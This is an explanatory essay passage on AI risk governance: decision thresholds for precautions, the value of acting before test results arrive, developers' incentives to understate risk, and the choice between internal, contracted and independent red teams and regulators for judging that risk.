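Someone who follows this rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a developer faces 50 separate risks, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing harm. On average, one of the risks causes harm, so 49 of the 50 precautions are unnecessary. The 50 precautions cost 500 in total and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 1,000, which is just enough to justify them. A long series of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the developer is too cautious.

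But false alarms can make later precautions less effective. If staff get used to ignoring warnings and a precaution's effectiveness falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The precaution's downsides also have to include everything useful it stops people doing, such as defensive security work.

A second objection is that nobody knows the probability well enough to compare it with 2 per cent. SaferAI's experts could differ widely even about familiar kinds of cyberattack. An honest estimate is often a range. The developer should act if the range is 5 to 30 per cent, but not if it is 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. If the range is 0.1 to 10 per cent, the rule doesn't settle whether to act, and averaging the two ends would only hide this.

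The problem is worst for very large harms. If the harm is a million and the other numbers stay the same, the rule is to act when the probability exceeds 0.002 per cent. No one can reliably tell a probability of 0.002 per cent from one of 0.0002 per cent, so almost any frightening story could justify almost any expense. Requiring evidence of plausibility for each step of the pathway would exclude many of these stories, but also some real dangers that researchers haven't yet learned to test for.

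Koessler and colleagues think the balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on values as well as evidence. A society that cares more about avoiding disasters than about losing benefits should set a lower threshold. The simple rule leaves out this preference because it treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly 100 times as bad as a loss of 10.

### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Running more tests before acting is a natural response to both objections, but harm may occur in the meantime.

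Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a risk is active. If it is, there is a 30 per cent chance of harm within the year, spread evenly over the months. The harm would be 1,000. A precaution costs 10 a year and would halve the expected harm. A three-month test would show for certain whether the risk is active.

| Choice | Expected benefit over the year, after the cost of the precaution |
|---|---|
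| Do nothing | 0 |
| Take the precaution for the whole year without testing | 20 |
| Wait for the test, then take the precaution only if the risk is active | 21 |
| Take the precaution now, and drop it after the test if the risk is latent | 26 |

Doing both is better here than only acting or only testing, which are about equally good. The developer has protection during the three months when it knows least, and drops that protection if the test is reassuring.

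OpenAI did something like this after the attack on Hugging Face. It first paused work in which its models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work and resumed it once it was secure enough. The company reported great expense and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

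The advantage of acting first depends on being able to reverse the precaution. A developer can lift a pause in a day, but a hospital that replaces a whole computer system can't get its money back if the test is reassuring. By contrast, a developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. Real tests are also less conclusive than the one in the example, so a developer may have to decide for itself what result would be good enough to end the precaution. It should decide this before it sees the result.

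### Who should judge

A developer pays for most of its own precautions, but other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the developer would bear only 50 of the 1,000 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it considers only its own losses, it will take precautions only when the probability of harm is above 40 per cent, instead of 2 per cent, even if it is honest about the evidence.

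A company also has reasons to find less evidence of risk. Goldstein and Sastry point out that employees who believe their company wants to release a product may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones. Koessler and colleagues expect a strict limit on risk to create pressure for low estimates. One of their remedies is to have different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one can easily skew the overall estimate.

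Stelling and colleagues found few independent checks in the companies' policies. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the 2026 version of that company's policy for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes violations harder to prove.

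Outsiders would have less reason to understate the risk, but none of them has all the evidence:

| Condition | Who usually has the best evidence | What limits their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The developer, and testers with full access to the model | The developer gains from a reassuring result, and testers may depend on it for access |
| Deployment | The developer, while it runs the model itself | It may not know about stolen accounts, and can't follow downloaded copies |
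| Barriers | The developer for safeguards; companies and suppliers for their own defences | Each sees only its own part of the pathway |
| Incentives | Police and intelligence agencies, and developers that ban criminal accounts | They mostly know about people they have caught or are watching |

Goldstein and Sastry compare three ways to organise red teams. A company's own staff know its models best but may lack expertise in weapons or crime. Outside contractors bring more kinds of expertise but often have to sign confidentiality agreements that may discourage them from speaking out. An independent body, such as a government institute, could choose the testers and make sure important findings become public. It would need strong security because it would have access to dangerous models.

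A government could combine these arrangements by running a few required tests for the most serious dangers and leaving a wider range of tests to the companies. AISI already tests some models for cyber capability, but a test by itself doesn't determine who may delay a release or on what grounds.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit on risk, because the public bears the harm. Developers would then have to show that they were within the limit, and the regulator would need enough expertise to check their estimates. Agreeing on a limit would be hard because it involves putting a value on lives and weighing them against the benefits of AI, but companies already do this implicitly every time they release a model.
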